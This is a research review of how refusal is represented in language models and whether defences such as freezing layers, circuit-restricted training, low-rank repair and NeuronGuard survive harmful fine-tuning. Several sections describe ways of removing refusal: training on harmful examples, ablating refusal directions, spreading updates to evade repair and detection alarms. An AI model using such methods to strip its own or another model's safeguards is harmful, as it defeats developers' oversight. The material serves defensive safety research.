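Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, tested whether base models refuse requests by presenting each request as part of a dialogue between a user and an assistant and letting the model write the assistant's reply. On average, three base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests, and the matching chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing indiscriminately.

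Adding refusal directions to the base models raised their refusal rate on harmful requests above 88% and also made them refuse harmless ones. Directions taken from the chat models were able to produce refusals in the base models. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals.

This is stronger evidence for reuse than similarity is. The base model's later layers turned the chat model's direction into a refusal, so that part of the mechanism existed before chat training. Chat training may still have built whatever activates the direction much more reliably.

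#### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

Base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot text in their pretraining data. Developers trained Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when its answers had begun to spread across the web. Commenters on the post pointed out that Qwen2's pretraining data included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models, and that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of theirs. Such models in effect get some safety training during pretraining.

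Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 7B because its pretraining data predate ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt. When steered with its own refusal direction, it often said it did not understand the request or could not help. Adding a refusal direction caused refusals, but removing it from the base model did not stop them. In Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA 1, removing Vicuna's own direction stopped refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not.

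Chat training therefore seems to have changed the mechanism more in LLaMA 1, the only model whose training data was free of ChatGPT text. But LLaMA 1 is also a weak model that sometimes repeated the instruction instead of answering, which could explain the difference. Pythia 12B, another model with older training data, refused 13% of harmful requests, according to a comment on the post.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a persona. It argues that pretraining text about AI helps shape this mix. If so, how much refusal a base model contains depends partly on when and how its developers collected the pretraining data.

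### SafeEvo's refusal circuits

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, searched base models for a small set of parts that can refuse on its own. Like SafeSeek, the search learns on-off switches, but only for the outputs of the gate, up and down matrices, of which Llama 3 8B has about a million. The model's weights stay frozen while training adjusts the switches to minimise

(error of the circuit on refusals) + (error of the remaining model on harmful answers) + 0.05 × (size of the circuit)

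The model should therefore refuse when every MLP output outside the circuit is off, and comply when only the circuit is off. The researchers tested the result on harmful requests from BeaverTails, a dataset they had not used in the search. The table shows the share of requests the model refused.

| Model | Intact model | Circuit alone | Model without circuit | Size of circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
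| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 100% | 0% | 0.74% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35% | 100% | 0% | 0.80% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 16% | 100% | 0% | 0.75% |

The test used only 50 prompts. (The exact figure for Qwen, 35.15%, can't come from 50 prompts, so the details are unclear.)

On 159 HarmBench prompts, removing the circuit from Llama raised the share of harmful answers from 48.4% to 91.2%, while removing an equal number of random outputs raised it only to 49.1%. In Qwen, removing the circuit raised the share from 32.7% to 88.7%, but random removal also had a large effect, raising it to 64.2%. The third model tested was an instruction-tuned Mistral, so its result is not evidence about pretraining alone.

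#### Whether the search creates the circuit

Choosing which outputs to keep is itself a form of training. Yu, Huang and colleagues trained the switches on 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. With a million switches, the search might assemble a refusing circuit from parts that do not work together in the intact model. The circuit's perfect scores make this more likely, because the intact model does not refuse every harmful request.

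This circuit, like SafeSeek's, might make the model refuse everything, so it also needs testing on harmless requests. Another useful control would be to run the same search for a behaviour the base model lacks, such as refusing questions about gardening. If the search found an equally small circuit for that, finding one for refusing harmful requests would be weak evidence about what pretraining had built.

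The removal test has a similar weakness. The search trained the remaining model to give harmful answers, so the rise to 91.2% partly measures how well that training worked. The random outputs are not an equal comparison because they were chosen without regard to their effect on behaviour.

The intact base models' refusals are the more convincing evidence because observing them requires no search. Like the results of Kissane and colleagues, they suggest that a weak connection between harm and refusal exists before safety training. The strength of this connection varies with the test, as the same Qwen model refused 35% of the BeaverTails requests and 61% of those from HarmBench. All three models date from after ChatGPT, so the connection may come from chatbot text in their training data.

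#### Circuits during safety training

Yu, Huang and colleagues also tracked the circuit through early safety training of Llama 3 8B. They started each checkpoint's search from the previous checkpoint's circuit. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints (shared neurons as a fraction of all neurons in either circuit) fell from 0.98 at the start to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints. The base model's circuit had an overlap of about 0.60 with those found after several steps of training.

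Circuits found by independent searches at a single checkpoint had an average overlap of only 0.26. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share about 41% of their neurons. Two random sets this small would share less than 1%, so the overlap is well above chance, but many different sets of neurons can evidently pass the same test.

This makes the drift hard to interpret. If one checkpoint contains many acceptable circuits, a search that continues from an earlier circuit could move among them even if the weights stayed the same. Repeating the continued search on unchanged weights would show how much of the decline comes from the search method. Starting from the previous circuit also favours high overlap, so the 0.98 is not strong evidence of continuity either.

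### Safety Circuit Alignment

If safety training builds on the base model's refusal circuit, training only that circuit should work better than training random neurons. Safety Circuit Alignment (SCA) applies this idea with a restricted form of LoRA:

W′ = W + MBA

M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each output in the circuit and a 0 for every other output, so training can change only the circuit's rows of each MLP matrix. Yu, Huang and colleagues compared SCA with ordinary LoRA and with the same restriction applied to random neurons. The table gives percentages, and lower is better in every column.

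| Model and training | Harmful answers: LoRA | Random neurons | SCA | Harmless requests refused: LoRA | Random neurons | SCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 17.0 | 18.9 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 17.0 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SFT | 0.6 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 28.4 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, DPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.8 | 8.0 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SFT | 0.6 | 9.4 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
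| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO | 16.4 | 37.7 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to 34% to 50% of the HarmBench requests. SCA reduced that share more than training random neurons did in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. Over four training seeds, its average advantage in each model was between 7 and 15 percentage points. The selected neurons are therefore a good place to train refusal.

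The comparison still favours SCA because the circuit search used refusals from the same dataset as the SFT runs, in effect giving SCA some training on that data before SFT began. Random neurons also worked fairly well, as the lowest-scoring channels did in Kasliwal and colleagues' experiment, so the circuit's success doesn't show that ordinary safety training uses it.

SCA's low over-refusal may also come partly from making the model less likely to refuse borderline requests in general, including harmful ones. On harmful prompts worded to resemble harmless ones, SCA with SFT cut Llama's rate of harmful answers only from 64.5% to 62.0%, while ordinary LoRA cut it to 50.5%.

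### Moving directions between base and tuned models

Du, Li and colleagues (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, 2025) provide the most direct evidence that post-training creates a new refusal direction. They computed separate refusal directions for the base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and the base direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two. They then added the directions for harmless requests and removed them for harmful ones. The table shows the share of requests refused.

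| Model receiving the direction | Harmless: unchanged | Own direction added | Base direction added | Harmful: unchanged | Own direction removed | Base direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | – | 21% | 17% | – |
| SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% | 98% | 1% | 95% |

The base model's refusal direction hardly affected the instruct model. It made the SFT model refuse most harmless requests, but removing it from either tuned model barely reduced refusals of harmful requests. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction.

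#### Why transfer can work in only one direction

Kissane and colleagues moved directions from chat models to base models, while Du and colleagues mainly tested the reverse, so both results can be right. For example, if the researcher measures both signals just after the connecting module in the toy model with the stronger connection, both directions have a harm signal of 1, but the refusal signal is 0.4 in the base direction and 1.2 in the tuned direction. Adding the tuned direction makes the base model refuse a harmless request because 1.2 exceeds the threshold, but adding the base direction to the tuned model supplies only 0.4, which is too little.

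One-way transfer is therefore compatible with a new connection between old features. However, the two toy directions have a cosine similarity of 0.88, while the two in Llama were far less similar. Unless the connection became many times stronger, something else must have changed, either in the model or in how the researchers measured it.

The researchers used a plain template for base Llama and took its direction from the fourth-last token, but they used the second-last token for the SFT model and the last for the instruct model. States at different tokens can carry different information, but this can't be the whole explanation for the base direction's weaker effect. The researchers used the last token and the same layer for both versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and of Gemma 2 9B, and the base direction still caused fewer refusals of harmless requests than the chat model's own direction did (27%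 against 68% in Qwen, and 9% against 75% in Gemma).

Another possible reason is the length of the vectors. Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, while Kissane and colleagues adjusted the strength. If the representations of harmful and harmless requests are closer together in a base model, its vector is shorter and has less effect, even if it points the right way.

Du and colleagues also computed a direction that separates true from false statements. It was very similar in the base and tuned models and could be transferred between them with little loss. Post-training evidently doesn't change every direction, which makes the difference for refusal more notable. But all models received the same text in the truth experiments, while differences in chat template complicate the refusal experiments.

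#### Evidence for a lower threshold

The SFT result looks more like a lower threshold for refusal. Adding the same base-model direction made 59% of harmless requests fail in the base model and 85% in the SFT model. In the toy model, a refusal signal of 0.4 is too weak for the base model but sufficient after training lowers the threshold to 0.3. Du and colleagues similarly suggest that the SFT model is more inclined to refuse. A stronger response to the same signal would have a similar effect, so distinguishing the two would require adding the direction in several amounts.

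These results also provide some evidence for reuse. The SFT model's direction made the instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests, almost as many as the instruct model's own direction did. The two models were post-trained separately from the same base, the SFT model by the Tulu 3 project and the instruct model by Meta. Their directions are nearly interchangeable for inducing refusal, which suggests that the base model influenced where refusal formed, although similar training data could have contributed.

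#### When the direction starts to work

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tracks the refusal direction through successive OLMo checkpoints. The base model rarely refused any of 60 harmful prompts, and removing its direction had almost no effect. The SFT checkpoint and all later ones refused nearly all the prompts, and their directions were closely aligned with the final model's. A working refusal direction was therefore present by the end of SFT and largely persisted through later training.

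The small effect of removing the refusal direction from the base model is weak evidence that the direction is absent, because the base model rarely refuses anyway. Adding the direction would better test whether the base model could already use it.

In OLMo, removing the direction also had a smaller effect after SFT than after later stages. The same was true in Llama, where the SFT model still refused 79% of harmful requests after removal and the instruct model refused only 1%. Models may come to depend more on a single direction during the stages that follow SFT, although the checkpoints also differ in their training data.

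### Features that appear only in the chat model

A refusal direction can only test for the contrast that the researcher chose in advance. Crosscoders search for differences more broadly. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It takes their hidden states at the same layer and on the same text, and describes both with one shared list of features, called latents. Each latent has one level of activity for a given token but a separate direction for each model:

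base state ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant

chat state ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + constant

Here fⱼ is the activity of latent j, and dⱼ is its direction vector in the model named in brackets. A latent counts as "chat-only" if this vector is long in the chat model and has almost no length in the base model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the standard way of training a crosscoder can make features the base model already has look new. The training penalises the length of every direction to keep the crosscoder's description simple. If a feature is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero even though the base model has the feature. The crosscoder may also describe the base model's version of a feature with a different combination of latents.

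To check for both errors, the researchers measured how well a scaled copy of each latent's chat direction explained the base model's states, then divided that by how well it explained the chat model's states. They calculated this ratio separately for the part of each state that the crosscoder had captured and the part it had missed. If a latent is specific to the chat model, both ratios should be close to zero.

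In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder labeled 3,176 latents as chat-only. Fewer than half passed the stricter test, which required ratios below 0.5 for the captured part and below 0.2 for the missed part. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that kept only the most active latents instead of penalizing length. It labeled fewer latents as chat-only, but most of them passed. These latents included one that responds to requests for harmful instructions, one for stereotypes and several for other reasons to refuse.

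These latents also affect behaviour. The researchers ranked the top 3,176 latents of the improved crosscoder by how specific they were to the chat model. Near the start of an answer, adding the more specific half to the base model's states closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the less specific half. The test used ordinary conversations, so it doesn't show how much these latents contribute to refusal.

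Even the surviving latents may not be new features. A crosscoder assigns a latent the same activity in both models, so it can't represent one feature that responds to different inputs in each. Suppose the base model activates a "declining" direction when a character in a story refuses, and the chat model activates the same direction after a harmful request. The crosscoder might need a separate chat-only latent for the second case, although only the connection between harmful requests and that direction is new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell new latents from old ones with changed activity.

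About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on chat-template tokens. Kissane and colleagues found that a larger Gemma 2 base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given that template. Some chat-only latents may therefore come from the model learning the format of a conversation, which has little to do with safety.

### Different training methods and different directions

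Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT with written reasoning before each decision, and ORPO, a form of preference training. In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods, which suggests that safety training does more than strengthen one pretrained direction. Ordinary SFT and ORPO gave the most similar directions, and SFT with reasoning gave the most distinct one.

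The components with the largest effects also differed between training methods. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after SFT was an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was the MLP module in layer 31, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLP modules. The starting weights were the same, so the base model doesn't fully determine how refusal works.

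The methods could still be connecting the same existing features by different routes. They also differed in training data as well as objective. Both kinds of SFT used 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were harmless, while ORPO used a separate set of 11,179 prompts. A model trained to reason first starts reasoning at the end of the prompt, so a direction measured there may reflect examining the request more than refusing it. Nguyen and colleagues compared the directions by angle. Adding each model's direction to the other models, as Du and colleagues did, would show whether directions that look different have the same effect.

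*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* reports that training on more varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more directions and weaken attacks that remove a single direction. One dominant direction may therefore come partly from the stock phrases in the training data and partly from the base model.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

People often decline requests because they can't help, so a model could learn a general way of declining in pretraining, which safety training then connects to harmful requests. LLaMA 1's claims of incompetence are consistent with this. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals due to missing knowledge share a mechanism with refusals due to safety. They studied instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and versions trained further on both kinds of refusal.

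Researchers wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked about something fictional or unknowable, and another asked for something unsafe or private. The other two were versions of these that the model could properly answer. For each kind of refusal, the researchers subtracted the model's average internal state on the answerable prompts from its average on the refused prompts to get a direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, a quarter to halfway through the network. Differences between them became more prominent in the upper layers.

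The two directions are not interchangeable, though. At the layer where they were most alike, a probe trained to recognise safety refusals identified refusals for lack of knowledge with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on refusals for lack of knowledge identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The direction for safety refusals seems to contain more of what the two have in common.

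The shared direction supports the idea that safety fine-tuning forms a new connection to an existing way of declining, but only if the model learned that way of declining in pretraining. Son and colleagues studied instruction-tuned models, and instruction tuning may have taught both kinds of refusal with similar phrases. Running the same matched prompts through the base models would show whether the two directions were already similar before instruction tuning.

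## Freezing the located layers during later fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune an aligned model for their own tasks. This can weaken refusal even if the new data contain nothing harmful, as Zhu, Zhao and colleagues found with worked solutions to reasoning problems. If refusal depends on a few layers, it might be protected by freezing those layers during fine-tuning.

### Safety layers and safety-critical units

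Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) proposed freezing these layers as a defence in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*. They report that a small set of neighbouring layers in the middle of an aligned model, which they call the safety layers, is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. Their search combines block scaling with a comparison of the vectors that normal and malicious requests produce inside the model. It identified layers 6 to 12 in Llama 3 8B, for example, and layers 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. Li, Su and colleagues tried to reproduce the search under the name SafeLayer.

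The defence, called safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), freezes the located layers and trains all the others. Li, Yao and colleagues considered fine-tuning on ordinary data and on backdoor data, which tie a behaviour to a trigger in the prompt. Their backdoor data contained nothing malicious. According to a seminar summary of the published version, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, SPPFT led to a much lower rate of harmful answers than full fine-tuning, with similar performance on the new task. According to the same summary, the study tested few models.

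Benign fine-tuning data don't train the model to comply with harmful requests. Any weakening of refusal is a side effect of learning something else, and freezing the right layers may be enough to prevent it. Harmful examples are a harder test of freezing because every training step pushes the unfrozen weights towards compliance.

The superficial safety alignment hypothesis applies a similar idea to smaller units, roughly single neurons. It holds that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and that a few units are enough for this choice. It sorts units into four kinds: safety-critical, utility-critical (serving general ability), complex (serving both), and redundant (serving neither). Its proponents report that freezing the safety-critical units preserves safety while the model learns a new task. Wei and colleagues froze the most safety-critical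 single weights, but fine-tuning could still remove refusal.

### A harder test on six models

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested freezing as a defense against harmful training data, assuming that whoever trains the model knows which layers are frozen. They used six aligned models from four families: Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 8B (built on Llama 3.1), two sizes of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B. The number of harmful examples ranged from 5 to 100. With no layers frozen, 100 examples cut refusals of harmful requests from over 90% to at most 6% in every model.

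An answer counted as a refusal if it was coherent and began with one of a fixed set of refusal phrases. Separately, Llama Guard 3 classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The two measures disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers, or about 11%. In 92% of these cases, the answer contained no stock refusal but Llama Guard 3 rated it safe.

#### Telling harmful requests apart after the damage

Lee and colleagues tested what the harmful training had left intact by training a probe on the original model's hidden states and applying it unchanged to the damaged model. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the model was trained on 100 harmful examples, the probe still scored 0.750 to 0.995, depending on the model, layer and training run. A classifier that used only the words of the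 request scored 0.834 to 0.846, so vocabulary accounts for part of the probe's performance.

Most of the ability to separate these requests evidently comes from pretraining, so the surviving signal isn't evidence that any safety training survived. In three base models without alignment training, new probes scored 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in the aligned versions.

The harmful training shifted the probe's scores. Harmful requests usually still scored higher than harmless ones, but in 49 of 72 measurements the probe classified at most 60% of requests correctly with the original cut-off. If later layers also respond only above a fixed level, a similar shift could stop refusal while leaving the harm signal readable. Lee and colleagues improved the probe's accuracy by moving its cut-off, but this did not test whether the model would refuse again.

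### The depth at which refusal returns

To locate the damage, Lee and colleagues ran the original and damaged models in lockstep throughout each answer, patching the original's full hidden state into the damaged model at one layer at a time. They define the transition depth as the shallowest measured layer where patching restores at least half of the refusals that patching the last layer restores.

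In Llama, refusal was at most 5% after patching layer 12 and between 77% and 91% after patching layer 15. The transition was therefore at layer 15. It was about halfway through the network in Tulu and both OLMo models, about 65% of the way through in Qwen, and about 81% in Yi. These depths are approximate because the main sweep covered only eight layers per model.

Inserting foreign hidden states might disrupt a model enough to make it refuse, so the researchers also patched in states from other prompts. States from harmless prompts restored at most 10% of refusals in Llama. States from a different harmful prompt restored about half at layer 18 and 90% to 95% at layer 27. By layer 27, the state seems to encode refusal in a form that works for almost any harmful request, while at layer 18 it still depends partly on the request.

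A patch of the full residual stream also carries the output of every earlier layer, so the corresponding defence is to freeze all layers up to the transition depth, not just layer 15.

### Freezing everything up to that depth

For Llama, Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17, because the transition averaged layer 17 in another set of runs. Freezing more than half the network might weaken the harmful training simply by leaving fewer weights to train, so as a control they froze the same number of layers at the other end. The table gives percentages after training on 100 harmful examples, with the range over three runs.

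| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals: original | Nothing frozen | Early layers frozen | Unsafe answers: nothing frozen | Early layers frozen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96 | 0 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 | 96–97 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100 | 1–6 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 | 89–92 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 | 84–88 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 | 89–96 |
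| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99 | 0–1 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 | 77–89 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93 | 0 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 | 92–97 |

Freezing did not preserve explicit refusal in any of the six models. The main experiments used LoRA adapters, but full fine-tuning of Llama gave the same result.

Lee and colleagues also froze the bands that Li, Yao and colleagues had published for four other models. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, these models refused at most 19% of harmful requests, down from more than 92%. None of the published bands did clearly better than an equally wide band elsewhere in the network.

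This doesn't overturn the earlier results, because the training data were different. Lee and colleagues describe the original tests as using backdoor or ordinary data, but the seminar summary of *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* also lists a scenario with harmful data. The two accounts could still be compatible, because freezing can work when there is very little harmful data.

#### Safe answers without a stock refusal

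Freezing the early layers reduced the share of answers the judge rated unsafe in all six models, most of all in OLMo 2 13B. The control reduced it much less. Answers that the judge rated safe despite having no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30% of the total. Nearly all of these were fluent, and two-thirds explicitly warned about legal or ethical problems. A typical one repeated the request and then added that it was illegal.

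Freezing therefore seems to have kept some of the model's tendency to object to harmful requests, while training removed its usual way of declining them. The refusal rate alone overstates how badly freezing failed. But the judge still rated most answers unsafe in most of the models, so freezing was at best a partial defence.

### When a few harmful examples enter by accident

Freezing works much better when fine-tuning uses fewer harmful examples. After five examples, Llama with layers 0 to 17 frozen still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, compared with at most 5% without freezing and 16% to 24% when layers at the other end of the model were frozen instead. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25.

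The limit varies between models. OLMo 2 7B kept nearly all its refusals after 25 examples, while Tulu kept 21% to 52% and Qwen 33% to 60%. In Yi, the control protected refusal almost as well after ten examples, so the choice of layers may not have mattered. In OLMo 2 13B, five or ten examples did little damage even without freezing, so the defence had little to prevent.

A provider is more likely to see harmful examples mixed into a customer's ordinary data. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on sets of 100 examples with different harmful shares:

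| Harmful examples in 100 | Refusals: nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

With five harmful examples, the frozen model also learned the customer's task. Its loss on unseen reference answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, close to the unfrozen model's 1.44 to 1.53. Freezing is therefore a useful safeguard against accidental contamination, but anyone who controls the data can defeat it by adding more harmful examples.

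### Where the damage moves

Lee and colleagues then repeated the lockstep test on Llama models trained with different numbers of frozen layers, each time on 100 harmful examples.

| Layers frozen | Transition depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30 or later |

Some of this movement is unavoidable because the frozen layers are identical in the two models. A patch there changes nothing, so the transition has to lie above them. But when layers 0 to 17 were frozen, the transition moved to layer 27 or 28, even though layer 18 was free to change. In the other five models it moved less, to between two and nine layers above the last frozen one.

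Patching in the other direction confirmed the new location in Llama. When the researchers copied the damaged model's state into the original model at layers 28, 30 and 31, refusal fell from at least 93% to zero. Copying in states from a model with harmless fine-tuning left refusal at 70% or higher. With the most layers frozen, the total update was about 0.55 times as large as in unrestricted training, but the average update to each trainable matrix was about 1.57 times as large.

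#### How few layers are enough

Training only the last layer on 100 harmful examples cut refusal rates to 13% or less in Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi. Refusal rates and the judge's safety ratings differed most for Qwen, where explicit refusals had nearly disappeared but the judge rated at most 3% of the answers unsafe.

The OLMo models were exceptions. With only the last two layers trainable, the 7-billion-parameter model still refused 33% to 50% of harmful requests and the 13-billion-parameter model 71% to 78%. With only the last layer trainable, these figures rose to 66% to 73% and 90% to 96%, and the larger model gave no unsafe answers. Freezing the same number of layers from the output end instead protected both models less well, so their position mattered. It isn't clear why these models differ. Freezing 39 of 40 layers also leaves a customer very little of the model to adapt.

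The results still don't support the idea of a middle safety band. When only the first four layers were trainable, refusal fell to 32% or less in all six models, including both OLMo models, and at least half of the answers were unsafe. Later fine-tuning can therefore still weaken refusal if the frozen band leaves those four layers trainable.

### Why recovery and protection come apart

A small change to the two-module model from the first section reproduces the main result. Suppose the aligned weights are 2 and 1, the harm signal is 1, and the model refuses if the result is at least 1. The last column shows what happens when a researcher patches in the aligned model's signal after the first module.

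| State | First weight | Second weight | Result | Refuses? | Result after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes | – |
| Harmful training, nothing frozen | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | No | 1.6 (refuses) |
| Harmful training, first weight frozen | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | No | 0.8 |

In the unrestricted case, patching after the first module restores refusal because the change to the second weight is too small to prevent it. The patch correctly locates the damage in that run, but it can't show what training would do if the first weight were frozen. In the last row, the change to the second weight is larger and is enough to prevent refusal, so patching after the first module has no effect and the recovery point moves upwards.

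Llama's results follow the same pattern. Unrestricted training also changed layers 18 to 31, but the model refused again once the original state was patched in at layer 15. When Lee and colleagues froze the early layers, training changed the upper layers in ways that stopped refusal on their own. Patching tests only the update that training made, but a defence has to hold against every update training could make. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that the layer causal tracing identifies for a stored fact is often not the best one to edit.

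Other ways of locating refusal don't match the transition depth either. When the number of harmful examples increased from 50 to 100, the update moved deeper into the network in all four models examined, while the average transition depth stayed the same. The last layer that writes the original model's refusal direction was above the transition in two models and below it in two. Removing that direction in the final layer alone was enough to stop refusal. The refusal signal therefore has to persist through every layer up to the output, and any trainable layer on the way can interfere with it.

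### Removing the two strongest directions

A developer can also try to undo harmful training. Lee and colleagues decomposed the update to each matrix into its singular directions and removed the strongest two. This restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100% in four models after short training that changed only the attention matrices. Removing two random directions never raised the rate above 26%. Across 12 runs of the repair, the models refused 94.0% of harmful requests on average, compared with 95.5% for the originals. The repaired models refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests.

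This result appears to locate the damage in two directions per matrix, but the random control is weak. Two random directions contain much less of the update than the strongest two, so removing the strongest two may repair more only because it removes more of the update.

The repair also worked less well when the training changed more matrices or ran longer, though neither variation was chosen to defeat it. In Llama, the repair restored 99% of the original refusal rate when training had changed only the attention matrices, 74% when it had also changed the MLP matrices, and 35% when that training had also run longer.

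The update became more concentrated with longer training. Its two strongest directions held about 50% of its squared size in the shortest runs and 60% in the longest. But the whole update was also about 3.5 times as long in the longest runs. By a rough calculation from these averages, the part left after the repair about tripled in length, which could explain why the model stayed damaged.

Training designed to defeat the repair spread the update almost evenly over many directions. The two strongest directions held only 15% of the update's squared size, and removing them did not restore any refusals.

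Before relying on the repair, a developer might check whether an update is unusually spread out. Lee and colleagues set an alarm threshold for this using 75 harmless fine-tuned versions of Llama, allowing about 5% false alarms. The alarm caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs, and all three came from training that had deliberately spread the update. Ten of the 11 it missed came from ordinary harmful training, which this measure could not distinguish from harmless training.

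### Five checks for a defence

From these failures, Lee and colleagues derive five checks for any defence that rests on finding where refusal is:

1. **Tell the attacker.** A defence has to work against someone who knows about it. Refusal fell to zero in such tests of both freezing and the two-direction repair.
2. **Report a range.** Developers need to know how much harmful data a defence can withstand. In Llama, freezing works at five examples and fails by 100.
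3. **Test harmless requests.** Adding the refusal direction back to a damaged Qwen model raised refusal of harmful requests to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of harmless ones.
4. **Use a matched control.** A projection in the style of Safe LoRA repaired two attacks designed around the two-direction repair, but shrinking the update by the same amount worked equally well.
5. **Give the defender something to observe.** A developer who can't see the training data needs another sign that the defence has failed, and the alarm missed most failures.

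The checks are sensible for any defence, although the experiments behind them are narrow. The experiments used one source of harmful examples, one type of training and at most 100 examples, and they tested the full series of frozen depths only on Llama. Broader tests could find cases where freezing works better, but it would still be unsafe against the training that already defeated it.

### Spreading refusal across more neurons

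During alignment itself, freezing can serve the opposite purpose and push refusal into more of the network. SafeNeuron, as Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, describe it, freezes the safety-critical neurons during DPO so that other neurons develop redundant ways to refuse. (This is a training method, while the SafeNeuron that Li, Su and colleagues tested is a way of ranking neurons.)

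Gao and colleagues object that SafeNeuron chooses its neurons only once, although the important ones change as training proceeds. Their own method, NeuronGuard, updates the list every 200 training steps. At each layer, a linear classifier learns to separate harmful from harmless requests, and the method selects the 5% of neurons that point most strongly towards "harmful". It then sets those neurons to zero and trains the model to refuse without them. The safety loss is

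L_safe = L_refusal + L_refusal without the selected neurons + L_consistency

The last term keeps the model's predictions similar with and without the selected neurons. As other neurons take over, the classifier selects them and the method silences them too.

Silencing refusal neurons during fine-tuning should cause other neurons to learn to replace them more than freezing them would. Suppose two neurons together supply a refusal signal of 2.4, and the model needs a signal of only 1 to refuse. If their weights are frozen, they still produce the signal, so the model already refuses and training changes the other neurons little. If their outputs are held at zero during training, the model fails to refuse until other neurons supply enough signal.

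Gao and colleagues tested the models against an attack that switches off safety neurons after training. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

| Model | No defence | SafeNeuron | NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 21% | 2% |
| Falcon3 7B | 81% | 28% | 2% |

When the researchers replaced the changing list in Llama with SafeNeuron's fixed one and kept everything else the same, unsafe answers rose from 4% to 29%. This supports their claim that a fixed list goes out of date. NeuronGuard also remained effective against an attacker who knew about it and kept searching for new safety neurons to remove.

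Some of the "safety neurons" may have little to do with refusing, because they were selected with a classifier for harmful requests. Such a classifier finds neurons that carry information about harm, and base models already contain much of this information. The evaluation measures unsafe answers and accuracy on ordinary tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, so it would not detect whether a model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

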